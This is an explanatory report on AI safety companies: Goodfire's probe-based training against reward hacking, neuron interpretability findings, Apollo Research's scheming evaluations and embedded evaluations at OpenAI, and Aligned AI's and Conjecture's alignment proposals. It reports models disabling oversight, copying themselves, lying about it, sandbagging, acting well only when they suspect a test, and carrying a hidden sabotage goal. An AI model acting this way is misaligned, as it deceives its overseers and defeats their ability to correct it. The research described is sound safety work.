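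Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, defended the research without endorsing its use in frontier models. He argued that developers already train on imperfect measures of a model's behaviour, and that nobody yet knows whether training on its internal computations is worse. He was more worried about methods that retrain the probe every few steps, because these might eventually make the model's concepts unreadable to any probe. He also doubted that interpretability was yet reliable enough to be the final check that critics wanted to protect. He thought frontier developers were unlikely to adopt the technique soon, because it would complicate their carefully optimised training systems.

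One critic replied that an engineer could add a probe's score to the training reward within days. Another thought that developers would use any method that seemed to work unless somebody had already proved it harmful, and that this would likely happen with reward hacking. A company might train a model against an internal detector, see the cheating disappear, and have no second detector to confirm that it was gone.

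In November Goodfire published work very close to this description. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth's article for TIME, describes a test in which models had to solve mathematical puzzles and could open a file of answers they had been told to leave alone. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. Goodfire used a probe to penalise this and says the technique sharply reduces cheating, but had tried it only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

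In this test the researchers could check the result without a probe, by recording whether the model opened the file, so it is good evidence that the method can change behaviour. It is weaker evidence for cases where nobody can observe the behaviour directly, such as a model that hides its aims. Those are the cases where critics most want a detector that has not been used in training. A fair test would train against one kind of detector, hold back several others, and check whether those still found deception that researchers had planted.

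Balsam has not dismissed the risk. In a later interview with Cognitive Revolution, he was fairly optimistic about monitoring but thought developers would ultimately have to control what models learn, and he named some training techniques he thought they should avoid. Commercial pressure remains, however, because customers pay to see less cheating and have little immediate reason to pay for proof that a different detector still works.

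### Readable neurons

Goodfire's researchers have also contributed ideas back to the field that supplied the company's first method. On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had worked on interpretability at OpenAI before joining Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay in which he questioned why anyone needed sparse autoencoders. He proposed, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and could often study neurons directly.

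Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as a sign that models pack unrelated concepts together. He noticed that the neuron responded to V-shaped outlines, including flames and fox faces. He thinks other neurons acquire related meanings as they develop. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

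He also reported audits of language models. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weights model, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job and another 7% or so had two related jobs. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model.

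Chance alone would change that last estimate by only about four percentage points either way. The definition of "one main meaning" matters much more. thezvi, a blog that reviewed the essay at length, pointed out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% compares different models and methods. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, and thought the definition was too loose. Knowing what each neuron usually does may also not be enough to predict what thousands of them do together.

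Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published the technical evidence in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They tested a model that sends each token to a few of its many specialised sections, called experts. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. If so few neurons matter at once, a person has far fewer to examine. They also found that automated descriptions of neurons could help predict when those neurons would fire.

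Others tested the claim within weeks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, and in the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest, so each prediction involved more parts to explain. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raised the separate concern that a description that fits ordinary text may not hold in unfamiliar situations. People want interpretability partly to anticipate how a model will behave in those situations.

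Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, provided more support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron contributed the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

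Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), is more useful to a company deciding what to build. Neurons selected without labelled examples steered models about as well as trained methods did. These neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, so a customer who wants monitoring would still need labelled data. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model, which is the kind of independent check at issue in the February dispute.

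Shone and Dunlap published less than six weeks after Cammarata's essay and may have started before it appeared. Anthropic also owns a stake in Goodfire, so their support is not entirely independent. Even so, Goodfire published findings that weakened the case for its own first product, in enough detail for outsiders to test them. Its commercial resources probably helped. In February 2026 Goodfire described recording three billion activations from a trillion-parameter model in one night, which few university groups could afford.

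The research also attracted a possible buyer. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while their staff were trying to understand why OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. A purchase would have returned that work to the company where Cammarata had once explained 1.7% of a model's neurons, and given a frontier developer direct control of the training methods that Goodfire's critics had worried about.

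## Apollo Research: from nonprofit evaluator to company with a product

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which started in 2023 as a nonprofit that tested whether AI models deceive their developers. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation with venture investors and a product to sell. Hobbhahn had earlier warned Eric Ho that a product could displace the research it was meant to fund, and with this change he took the same risk. Apollo publishes a list of its evaluations, so outsiders can compare its work before and after the change.

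### Testing models for hidden aims

Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A model that schemed well would look harmless in an ordinary test, so Apollo's researchers build situations in which a model could advance a goal by deceiving someone. When they tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they set up conflicts between its goal and its developers' and gave it chances to disable its oversight, copy itself elsewhere or alter data. They then questioned it to see whether it would deny what it had done. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that o1 schemed, and that several of six frontier models could scheme when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. The models picked up the goal during the test, so these results show that they were capable of scheming, not that they already had such aims.

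Apollo mostly passed on its knowledge under contract or through partnerships. In its first year, it developed deception tests for the UK government's AI Security Institute and red-teamed OpenAI's fine-tuning service before release. By December 2024 it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But it was still looking for philanthropists who would regularly commit seven-figure sums, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

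In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a study of whether training could stop models from acting covertly, described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). The researchers did not think current models could carry out elaborate schemes, so they counted simpler covert actions, such as lying, withholding information or deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules that forbade such actions, then tested them in more than 180 environments that went well beyond the training examples. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.

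This is roughly a thirtyfold improvement, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. They took more covert actions when the researchers removed these remarks and fewer when the researchers added such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they suspected a test, and nobody knows how much would remain in ordinary use. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model the hidden aim of sabotaging a future model. Further training suppressed this aim, but adversarial prompts brought it back.

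These findings also affected Apollo's future as an organisation. If models can recognise a test, an evaluator who sees them only briefly before release will learn less from each new generation. Since the conversion, Apollo has tried looking for other evidence, both in real use and during training.

### What Hobbhahn had warned about

In his reply to Ho's list of business ideas, Hobbhahn said Apollo had been considering whether to become a for-profit organisation itself. He described a company that sets out to evaluate the most capable models because they are the most likely to be dangerous. It soon finds that only a few companies build such models, while many others use ordinary AI systems and would pay well to have their applications tested. The company gradually does more of the profitable work and less of the work that matters most for safety.

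He also worried that a company selling a product only to fund its research might still put its best people on the product if it had to choose, because it needs the income to survive. Employees feel pressure from investors, status and growth every day, whereas the benefits of safety research are harder to see.

Hobbhahn worried most that founders could justify each of these decisions at the time. More revenue does help a company hire, and a stronger company can do more research. But some investors may have joined only for the product, and some new staff may only want to build it, so the founders find it increasingly difficult to turn back. He thought profitable safety work was possible but hard, and advised founders to take money only from people who fully understood their mission.

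Another reader objected that this comparison assumed researchers had another source of money, when most did not. Apollo's own fundraising a year later lent some support to this objection. A nonprofit can also drift towards whatever its donors want to support, and it may be too small to influence anyone.

### The conversion and the first product

In its January 20, 2026 announcement, Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It also argued that safety research and tools were far behind what was needed, and that AI safety would become a large market, which it wanted to help shape. Apollo had told its philanthropic funders from the start that it might convert. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at an independent valuation, much as Elicit had bought Ought's.

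The venture firm 50Y (Fifty Years) led the seed round, as it had for Elicit, and nine other investors took part. Apollo did not disclose the amount but said investors had offered more than it needed. It chose investors who it said "understand and support our mission", as Hobbhahn had advised. Philanthropists were to continue funding part of the governance work and some of the research.

The investors' money was for a separate product team. Its first product, Watcher, is for companies that use coding agents. It helps security staff and engineers see what these agents are doing and stop unwanted actions, such as leaking a password or changing files outside the assigned task. Apollo planned to sell first to companies building or using the most advanced agents and to adapt its tools for a broader market later.

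This product could reasonably help Apollo's research. A coding agent working in a real company gets fewer cues that it is being tested than a model in one of Apollo's artificial situations, so its mistakes may be more informative. Apollo's monitoring team has one group for research and another for the product, and it plans to use what it learns from customers to improve its monitors and to publish the findings. The product could also bring alignment knowledge to ordinary companies that would not read a paper on scheming.

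However, as with Gray Swan's products, security is easier to sell. Scheming may be rare or absent in today's products, so better detection would be hard to demonstrate to a buyer. The product team will therefore get much clearer feedback about leaks, even if everyone on it cares more about scheming.

### The record since January 2026

Apollo has not so far reduced its published work on frontier models. Between January 20 and early September 2026, it completed assessments for five releases, four from OpenAI and one from Meta. In the same period of 2025, it completed assessments for four, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. This is a crude measure, because developers may be releasing models more often and a list of reports does not show how much work went into each.

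In February 2026 Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research (2026) later listed Opus 4.6 among the models that had speculated during evaluations that they were being tested, which may be why Apollo declined. A company mainly interested in pleasing its customers would probably have found something to report, so the decision is modest evidence that Apollo was not putting commercial interests first.

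Apollo's research priorities have changed, though not in the direction Hobbhahn feared. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes evaluations as "now our second priority", behind more basic research into how scheming arises. The researchers want to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. Evaluations of today's models can suggest hypotheses but cannot answer either question. In July, Apollo published evidence that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models makes them more inclined to do whatever they think their grader rewards. The evidence came from Apollo's work with OpenAI and was unflattering to OpenAI, which trains its models this way.

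In May, Apollo was recruiting for scheming research and monitoring in London and San Francisco. It had three people in its San Francisco office and planned to have more than ten there by the end of the year. It also planned an office in Washington for its policy work. These plans show that Apollo meant to expand its research as well as its product, but not how many people it eventually hired for each.

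Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists Hobbhahn, the chief executive, under "Monitoring & Product", while Alexander Meinke is head of research. This is the clearest sign of the pull towards the product, because a chief executive's attention is valuable and Hobbhahn's expertise is in research. But it is normal for the head of a young company to work on its first product, and the researchers may benefit from a leader with no product to sell.

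The part of the warning about customers is the hardest to check, because the May update named no Watcher customers and gave no revenue. Apollo's website now invites visitors to try the product, so Apollo may already be reaching beyond the most advanced users of agents. Selling to less advanced users would fit Hobbhahn's description of drift, but the income could also make Apollo less dependent on the few frontier developers whose models it evaluates. That would make it easier for Apollo to refuse a contract with unacceptable terms.

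It is too early to say whether Apollo has avoided the problem, because it has had less than a year to drift. While investors' money lasts, it can expand both teams and postpone choosing between them. Better evidence will come after Apollo has missed a sales target or had to cut costs. Hobbhahn's safeguards would deserve some credit if Apollo then protected research that no customer had ordered. Moving those researchers to Watcher and describing the move as temporary would closely match what he predicted.

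### Evaluators inside a frontier developer

In autumn 2026 Apollo began promoting embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work temporarily inside an AI company and examine how it trains and uses its models. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because they arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model might also cause harm within the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone.

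Sam Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On November 16 Apollo announced a pilot in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. The team will look for incentives to do this in training, try to provoke it in tests, search for cases in OpenAI's internal use, and check whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

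The team will have much more access than an ordinary outside tester. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists relevant code and training data, reinforcement learning records that include the models' reasoning and rewards, and the ability to question intermediate versions of a model. The access covers only agreed models, periods and claims. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has promised not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

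A team that stays for four months should learn more than the visitors to Collins's laser laboratories did, but Apollo's staff can speak only to employees whom OpenAI selects. Under a rule that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its two planned reports, though Apollo may explain how such restrictions affected its conclusions.

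Several critics regard this as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors examine. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the terms made it easy for the company to hide things. As thezvi points out, evaluators cannot access Slack, where employees discuss their work, and no assessment will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

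The critics are correct that this is well short of employee-level access, but Apollo's right to explain the limits is still valuable because readers can take them into account. Readers should give much more weight to a report that finds subversion than to one that finds none. The records Apollo did not see are unlikely to reverse a finding that a model tampered with its own oversight, but they could contain a case of tampering when Apollo reports none.

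In the pilot, six people will work on some of the most advanced models in existence, which is the work Hobbhahn expected a commercial evaluator to neglect. But Apollo depends on OpenAI for access and needs its cooperation for any longer arrangement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one way to reduce this dependence. Transluce, a nonprofit in the same programme, is accepting no payment from OpenAI for its six-week assessment apart from computing, equipment and workspace. It still needs OpenAI's approval for its staff and for any extra access.

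Apollo generally charges a market rate for evaluations. It promises in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) not to accept payment that depends on the result, or grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation must stay out of its evaluation. Apollo published these rules two months before it announced the product team, and they do not clearly cover product sales. If OpenAI bought Watcher for thousands of engineers, Apollo would have a large financial reason to keep OpenAI happy without breaking any of these rules. Apollo could close this gap by refusing to sell Watcher to companies it evaluates, but those companies are also among the customers who would benefit most from it. An easier remedy would be to publish how much each of them pays for Watcher.

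Embedding evaluators could also help knowledge spread between frontier developers. Apollo Research argues that one outside group could build up expertise in detecting scheming and apply it at several companies, none of which has a strong commercial reason to develop it alone. Evaluators could not share one company's secrets with another, but they would remember which signs of trouble had been worth pursuing. This requires more than a pilot with one company. A startup that only rents a model would benefit indirectly, if the developer fixed what the evaluators found or if Apollo used the experience to improve its monitors.

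### What a mission director can block

Apollo's main structural safeguard is a pair of "mission seats" on its board, the third and the sixth. Holders must be independent of the company and its funders, and a special mandate allows them to put the mission before other considerations. The board had three members when Apollo announced the conversion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, holds the first mission seat. The second will exist only if the board grows to six.

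The mandate lets Kokotajlo vote against a profitable plan purely because it would harm the mission, a freedom the other directors do not have. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring objected that directors of a public benefit corporation would be partly beholden to shareholders, as AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* reports. Kokotajlo can also question the chief executive, try to persuade the other directors, and resign publicly if they ignore him.

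But Apollo Research did not describe any veto for mission directors when it announced the seats, or explain who can appoint and remove them. In most US companies, the shareholders do both. If that is true of Apollo, investors who gained a majority of the votes could replace a mission director who opposed them, provided the successor met the independence test.

Without a veto, a mission director's influence depends on the size of the board. The table applies when every director votes, proposals pass by simple majority, and tied proposals fail.

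| Directors | Mission directors | Votes needed to pass a proposal | Other directors needed to help block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Lead investors often ask for a board seat in a large funding round. If the next two rounds each added an investor to the board, Apollo would have five directors, and Kokotajlo would need two allies instead of one. The sixth seat would restore the earlier balance, but the announcement doesn't require Apollo to create it. Investors also commonly negotiate their own veto over decisions such as selling the company or issuing new shares, which could give them a power the mission directors lack.

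Luthien, another AI safety organisation that is becoming a public benefit corporation, has chosen different protections. A separate body will elect its mission director, which should make the director harder for investors to remove, but Luthien has postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. Its founders also hold shares with seven votes each. If everyone else has one vote per share, the founders keep control as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects Luthien against its investors but not against its founders, and Hobbhahn's warning was largely about founders rationalising their own decisions.

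Boards are also poorly placed to notice the kind of drift he described. They vote on selling the company, raising money or changing its purpose, where a mission director could at least force a debate, but not usually on whether two researchers should spend a month helping a Watcher customer or whether the next hire should be an engineer or a scientist. Dozens of such decisions could turn Apollo into an ordinary software company without the board ever considering a proposal that Kokotajlo could oppose. He would have a better chance of stopping this if Apollo regularly told its board, and preferably the public, how many people and how much computing it devotes to research that no customer has ordered.

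## Aligned AI and Conjecture: companies founded on an alignment proposal

Apollo Research was already working for frontier developers when it built a product, whereas two British startups began with ideas about making AI safe and had to find paying customers later. Aligned AI, in Oxford, wanted AI systems to apply their goals correctly in unfamiliar situations. Conjecture, in London, adopted a plan to build systems whose abilities people could understand and limit.

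The success or failure of a company founded on an alignment proposal is weak evidence of how good the proposal is. The company can run out of money even if its method works, or do well by selling something else.

### Why Gorman chose a company

Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI with Stuart Armstrong, who had been a senior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Companies House's *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)* gives its incorporation date as 13 December 2021. While they were doing research together, Gorman occasionally asked Armstrong how alignment methods would get into the AI systems people were building. He answered that OpenAI, DeepMind and similar developers would build them in. She then asked about everybody else, and they started the company to address that question.

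Gorman compared the product she had in mind to the software that engineers use to design bridges and skyscrapers. Engineers would want it even without regulations, because they don't want their bridges to collapse. Similarly, she expected companies to pay for safer AI to avoid bad publicity and legal settlements. She also hoped a company would attract talented people who would otherwise take well-paid jobs elsewhere and give part of their salary to charity.

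Aligned AI started with the research, which she compared to working out the engineering principles before writing the design software. The company therefore had to pay for research without knowing how long it would take, and before it had much to sell.

### Concept extrapolation

The 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* gives a simple example of the problem. An AI gets a higher reward for pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them than for pictures of unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. As long as the words and faces match, the AI has no reason to distinguish between them. If it later becomes able to change the text, it can write "happy" on a picture of somebody miserable. Armstrong calls this breakdown "model splintering". Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend the original goal sensibly after this happens. The AI notices that the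 words and faces no longer match and proposes a separate goal for each.

How many goals the AI should propose is not obvious. Armstrong described pictures with one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But every curve in either digit also predicts the right label, so the pictures fit hundreds of rules. New pictures narrow these down, even without labels. If many show a zero above a one, the AI should distinguish the top digit from the bottom one. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it needs to make a different distinction.

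Armstrong did not claim that this would always work. A car painted a new colour is still a car, but people could extend an idea such as human flourishing in several conflicting ways. He called the difficulty of extending human values safely "far more an experimental question than it is a theoretical one".

### The CoinRun experiment

The company's best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent avoids monsters and lava to reach a coin. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so the agent can earn the full reward by learning to reach that end rather than the intended goal of getting the coin. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

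Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary agent on 100,000 levels of *CoinRun* for 200 million time steps, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. In one level, it passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

Aligned AI's own agent used the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). After the usual training, the agent explored 50 levels with misplaced coins and recorded the first 50 time steps, without receiving any reward. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate rewards, corresponding to R and R′. A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for each and choose the one with the coin. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and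 tried to maximise the average of both candidates.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% | – |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues called this more than a fourfold improvement, because 16.20 is about 4.5 times 3.63. Coins missed per 100 levels fell from about 41 to 28, a 31% reduction. Both calculations are correct, but the reduction in failures would matter more to a customer. *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* (Kahn, 2023) gives 59% as the score of the previous best software. That was the score of the paper's ordinary agent, which used no method for avoiding goal misgeneralisation, so the comparison doesn't show that ACE beat a rival.

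The agents' behaviour is better evidence that ACE changed the goal. In the level where the ordinary agent got stuck at the wall, the ACE agent jumped back for the coin. But only the ACE agent had practised in the new levels, and the experiment didn't include an agent with the same extra practice at running right, which would have shown how much the practice helped. It also didn't include an agent trained on the true reward in those levels, which would have shown how many of the remaining misses were due to monsters and lava. The paper gives a single score for each agent and doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs.

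ACE needs examples from the new setting, which limits where a company could use it. A factory could let a robot collect images before relying on the robot, but a self-driving car may have to respond correctly to the first pedestrian it meets away from a crossing. Armstrong told Kahn that ACE made good progress with half as many examples, and that the company wanted it to work on the first one.

### Whether anyone checked it

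Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE as proprietary. They report the algorithm's inputs and outputs but not how it found the two candidates, so another laboratory could not repeat the experiment from the paper. Aligned AI promised in its announcement, *Alignment can improve generalisation*, that ACE and several demonstrations would "be available for testing soon", but outsiders do not seem to have published any tests. Other researchers were able to correct Gray Swan's first results for circuit breakers, but nobody outside Aligned AI has had the same chance with ACE.

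Other groups have kept working on goal misgeneralisation without building on ACE. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, also used CoinRun and let the agent ask an expert which action to take. They believed they were the first to study asking for help with this problem. They did not cite ACE, although ACE's agent had relied on a human choice a year earlier. Asking for help improved the results, but the agent usually asked only at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin. Asking at random moments worked about as well as the best practical method they tried.

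Their explanation was that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. To investigate this, they trained two programs to decide when to ask for help, giving them access to the test levels, which a real system would not have. The program that saw the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that saw only the agent's internal state asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. This result supports ACE's decision to work from images. It also matters for monitoring models with probes, because a probe cannot detect something that the model doesn't represent.

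Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, changed the training instead. Suppose the best possible score in a level is 1, and the coin is away from the right-hand end in one training level in 1,000. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.001 on average, which ordinary training may never correct. They used a second program to search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In this example, it would keep choosing levels where the coin is away from the right-hand end until the agent learned to look for it. In their experiments on simple grid worlds, this method was more robust than ordinary training, though it sometimes failed. They discuss several other remedies for goal misgeneralisation, but not ACE.

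The simplest remedy for CoinRun is to move the coin around during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that even mild variety in its position was enough to produce the intended goal. A customer would therefore compare ACE with several alternatives, which require different things:

| Remedy | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| More varied training examples | To know which features to vary |
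| Training on the agent's worst levels | A simulator that can produce revealing situations, and a correct reward in them |
| Asking an expert during use | An expert who is available, and an agent that asks in time |
| ACE | Unlabelled examples of the new situation and, for the best result, one human choice |

ACE would be most valuable to a developer who can collect examples from a new setting but doesn't know how it will differ. Many companies must be in this position, but they can't tell from the CoinRun result alone whether ACE can find the important difference in a busy warehouse or a set of medical records.

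Readers of the company's announcement raised other doubts. One asked how anyone could be sure they were choosing between the two intended features, such as a smile and a coloured bar. Another argued that an AI capable of doing science would notice both possible goals and test them without special help, while a less capable AI would be less dangerous. If this is right, ACE matters less for preventing catastrophe but is no less useful to Gorman's intended customers, who have to make today's limited systems reliable.

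Brown and Young (2026) wrote in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that the field still lacked a principled understanding of how an agent's training shapes its behaviour in new environments. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered each 276 pairs of objects. The agents tended to choose by shape more than colour. Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, even when the later training did not reward those features. If larger models behave similarly, a startup that fine-tunes another company's model may inherit goals that its own training does not remove.

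### What Aligned AI sold

Shortly before the CoinRun announcement, Aligned AI raised $730,000 from angel investors at a valuation of $24 million. At an assumed cost of $150,000 per employee per year, this would have paid five people for a little under a year. Gorman suggested using ACE in robots and in software that moderates online discussions. Kahn reported that a patent was pending but named no customers.

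The company also worked on language models. According to *Aligned AI's breakthrough enables AI systems to "think" in human-like concepts*, a press release published by Silicon Canals, it released an open-source program for screening prompts in 2022. It won a prize in September 2023 for EquitAI, which constrains a language model to produce text without gender bias, and faAIr, which measures such bias. *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, an undated interview by EnSpire Oxford, Oxford University's entrepreneurship programme, reports that ACE, EquitAI and another method, ClassifAI, have become intellectual property, patents and products. Gorman said the money came from angel investors and from bootstrapping (paying for growth from the founders' own resources or early income). The interview does not name any customers either.

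In January 2025, Armstrong, Gorman and two university researchers published another way to screen prompts. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reported that it blocked at least 99.8% of the successful attacks in two collections. This is closer to what security companies sell, but it doesn't necessarily mean that Aligned AI had given up on ACE, because the company had been screening prompts since 2022.

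Companies House listed Aligned AI as active in May 2024, and the 2025 paper still lists it as the founders' employer. Neither source shows whether the company was trading in 2026 or had ever earned much from ACE. Small private companies don't always announce their customers, so the lack of named buyers is not evidence that Aligned AI had none.

### Conjecture and Cognitive Emulation

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture, an alignment research startup, in April 2022, according to Longterm Wiki. Leahy had founded and led EleutherAI, which Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023) describes as the largest online community devoted to large language models. Conjecture's early work included interpretability research and a view of language models as simulators.

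In February 2023 Conjecture announced a new main direction. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes building "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking. The developers of a boundable system can say in advance what it will not be able to do. Conjecture thought building such systems would be far simpler than making an AGI share human goals, and a useful step towards doing so.

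The name comes from the idea that such a system should reason in a way people recognise. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* explains that the system would be good at chess for the same reasons people are. If it made a bad move, a good player could follow its reasoning and find the mistake. An ordinary neural network might play better but choose its moves in a way nobody can follow.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* describes the idea more like a business product. Conjecture would train language models for specific, predictable tasks, build a system from components that use these models sparingly, and automate real workflows before moving on to harder ones. It contrasts this approach with training one extremely capable model, making it as general as possible, and then giving it tools.

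An insurance assistant built this way might use one model to extract the date and type of damage from a customer's letter. An ordinary program would compare these with the policy, and another model would write a reply explaining the decision. If no component could alter the policy or make a payment, the company would know that the assistant couldn't either, whatever the letter contained.

The components would have to be very reliable. If a task has 20 steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 98% of the time. Dividing the work makes it easier to find and fix the step that failed, as Ought discovered with Elicit. But a customer who mainly wants letters answered will compare the result with a single general model, which may take much less work to set up.

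### Criticism of the proposal

Conjecture withheld most of the technical details, so outsiders could not check whether the design would achieve its aim. *Cognitive Emulation* explains that other developers were racing to build AI as powerful and general as possible, and Conjecture presumably did not want to help them. Three readers who spent several hours on the proposal asked what the building blocks would be, and which existing systems were both powerful and understandable to people. The later account partly answers these questions by describing specialised models and components, but the inner workings of any component that contains a language model are still hard to understand.

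*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* objects that if a system were kept secret for safety, outsiders would have to take its safety on trust, much as they do with ordinary models. If Conjecture succeeded, news of a powerful new design might lead others to copy it without the same caution. The critic wondered whether the project was "just another horse entering the race". In keeping the system secret, Conjecture recognised the danger of copying but did not solve the problem of trust. It could have done so by giving a few outside evaluators access under a confidentiality agreement, as frontier developers have done with Apollo.

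One commenter on the *Cognitive Emulation* post thought that a small organisation contributes most through work that others can add to their own systems, such as Conjecture's earlier interpretability research. The commenter considered Cognitive Emulation so separate from other work that it would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another reader replied that nobody knew how to solve alignment, so a proposal that was very different and not obviously bad deserved credit.

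Society benefits if a few groups try unusual ideas, but an idea that works only as a complete system is difficult to transfer. A product team could add a published interpretability tool to its model in an afternoon, but to adopt Cognitive Emulation it would have to replace the model and much of its software.

In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (October 2026), Singh describes Conjecture as a research startup that "has investigated" the design. Singh does not report whether Conjecture finished or sold such a system, or how much money the company had.

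### Failure of the method and failure of the business

If either company had stalled, there could be at least four reasons: its method did not work, nobody wanted to buy it, the money ran out, or the founders chose to do something else. These require different evidence. Tests would show whether the method failed, sales attempts and cancelled pilots would show a lack of buyers, and accounts would show how much money was left. A change of strategy usually appears in the company's announcements, although founders may announce one because of the other three problems.

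For Aligned AI, the CoinRun result is evidence against the first explanation, but only for a simple game and only if outsiders could reproduce it. A shortage of money is plausible given the small funding round, but not established. Transfer most clearly broke down earlier, when the promised public testing did not produce a published outside result, so a robot maker considering ACE would have had to rely on the company's own experiment in a video game.

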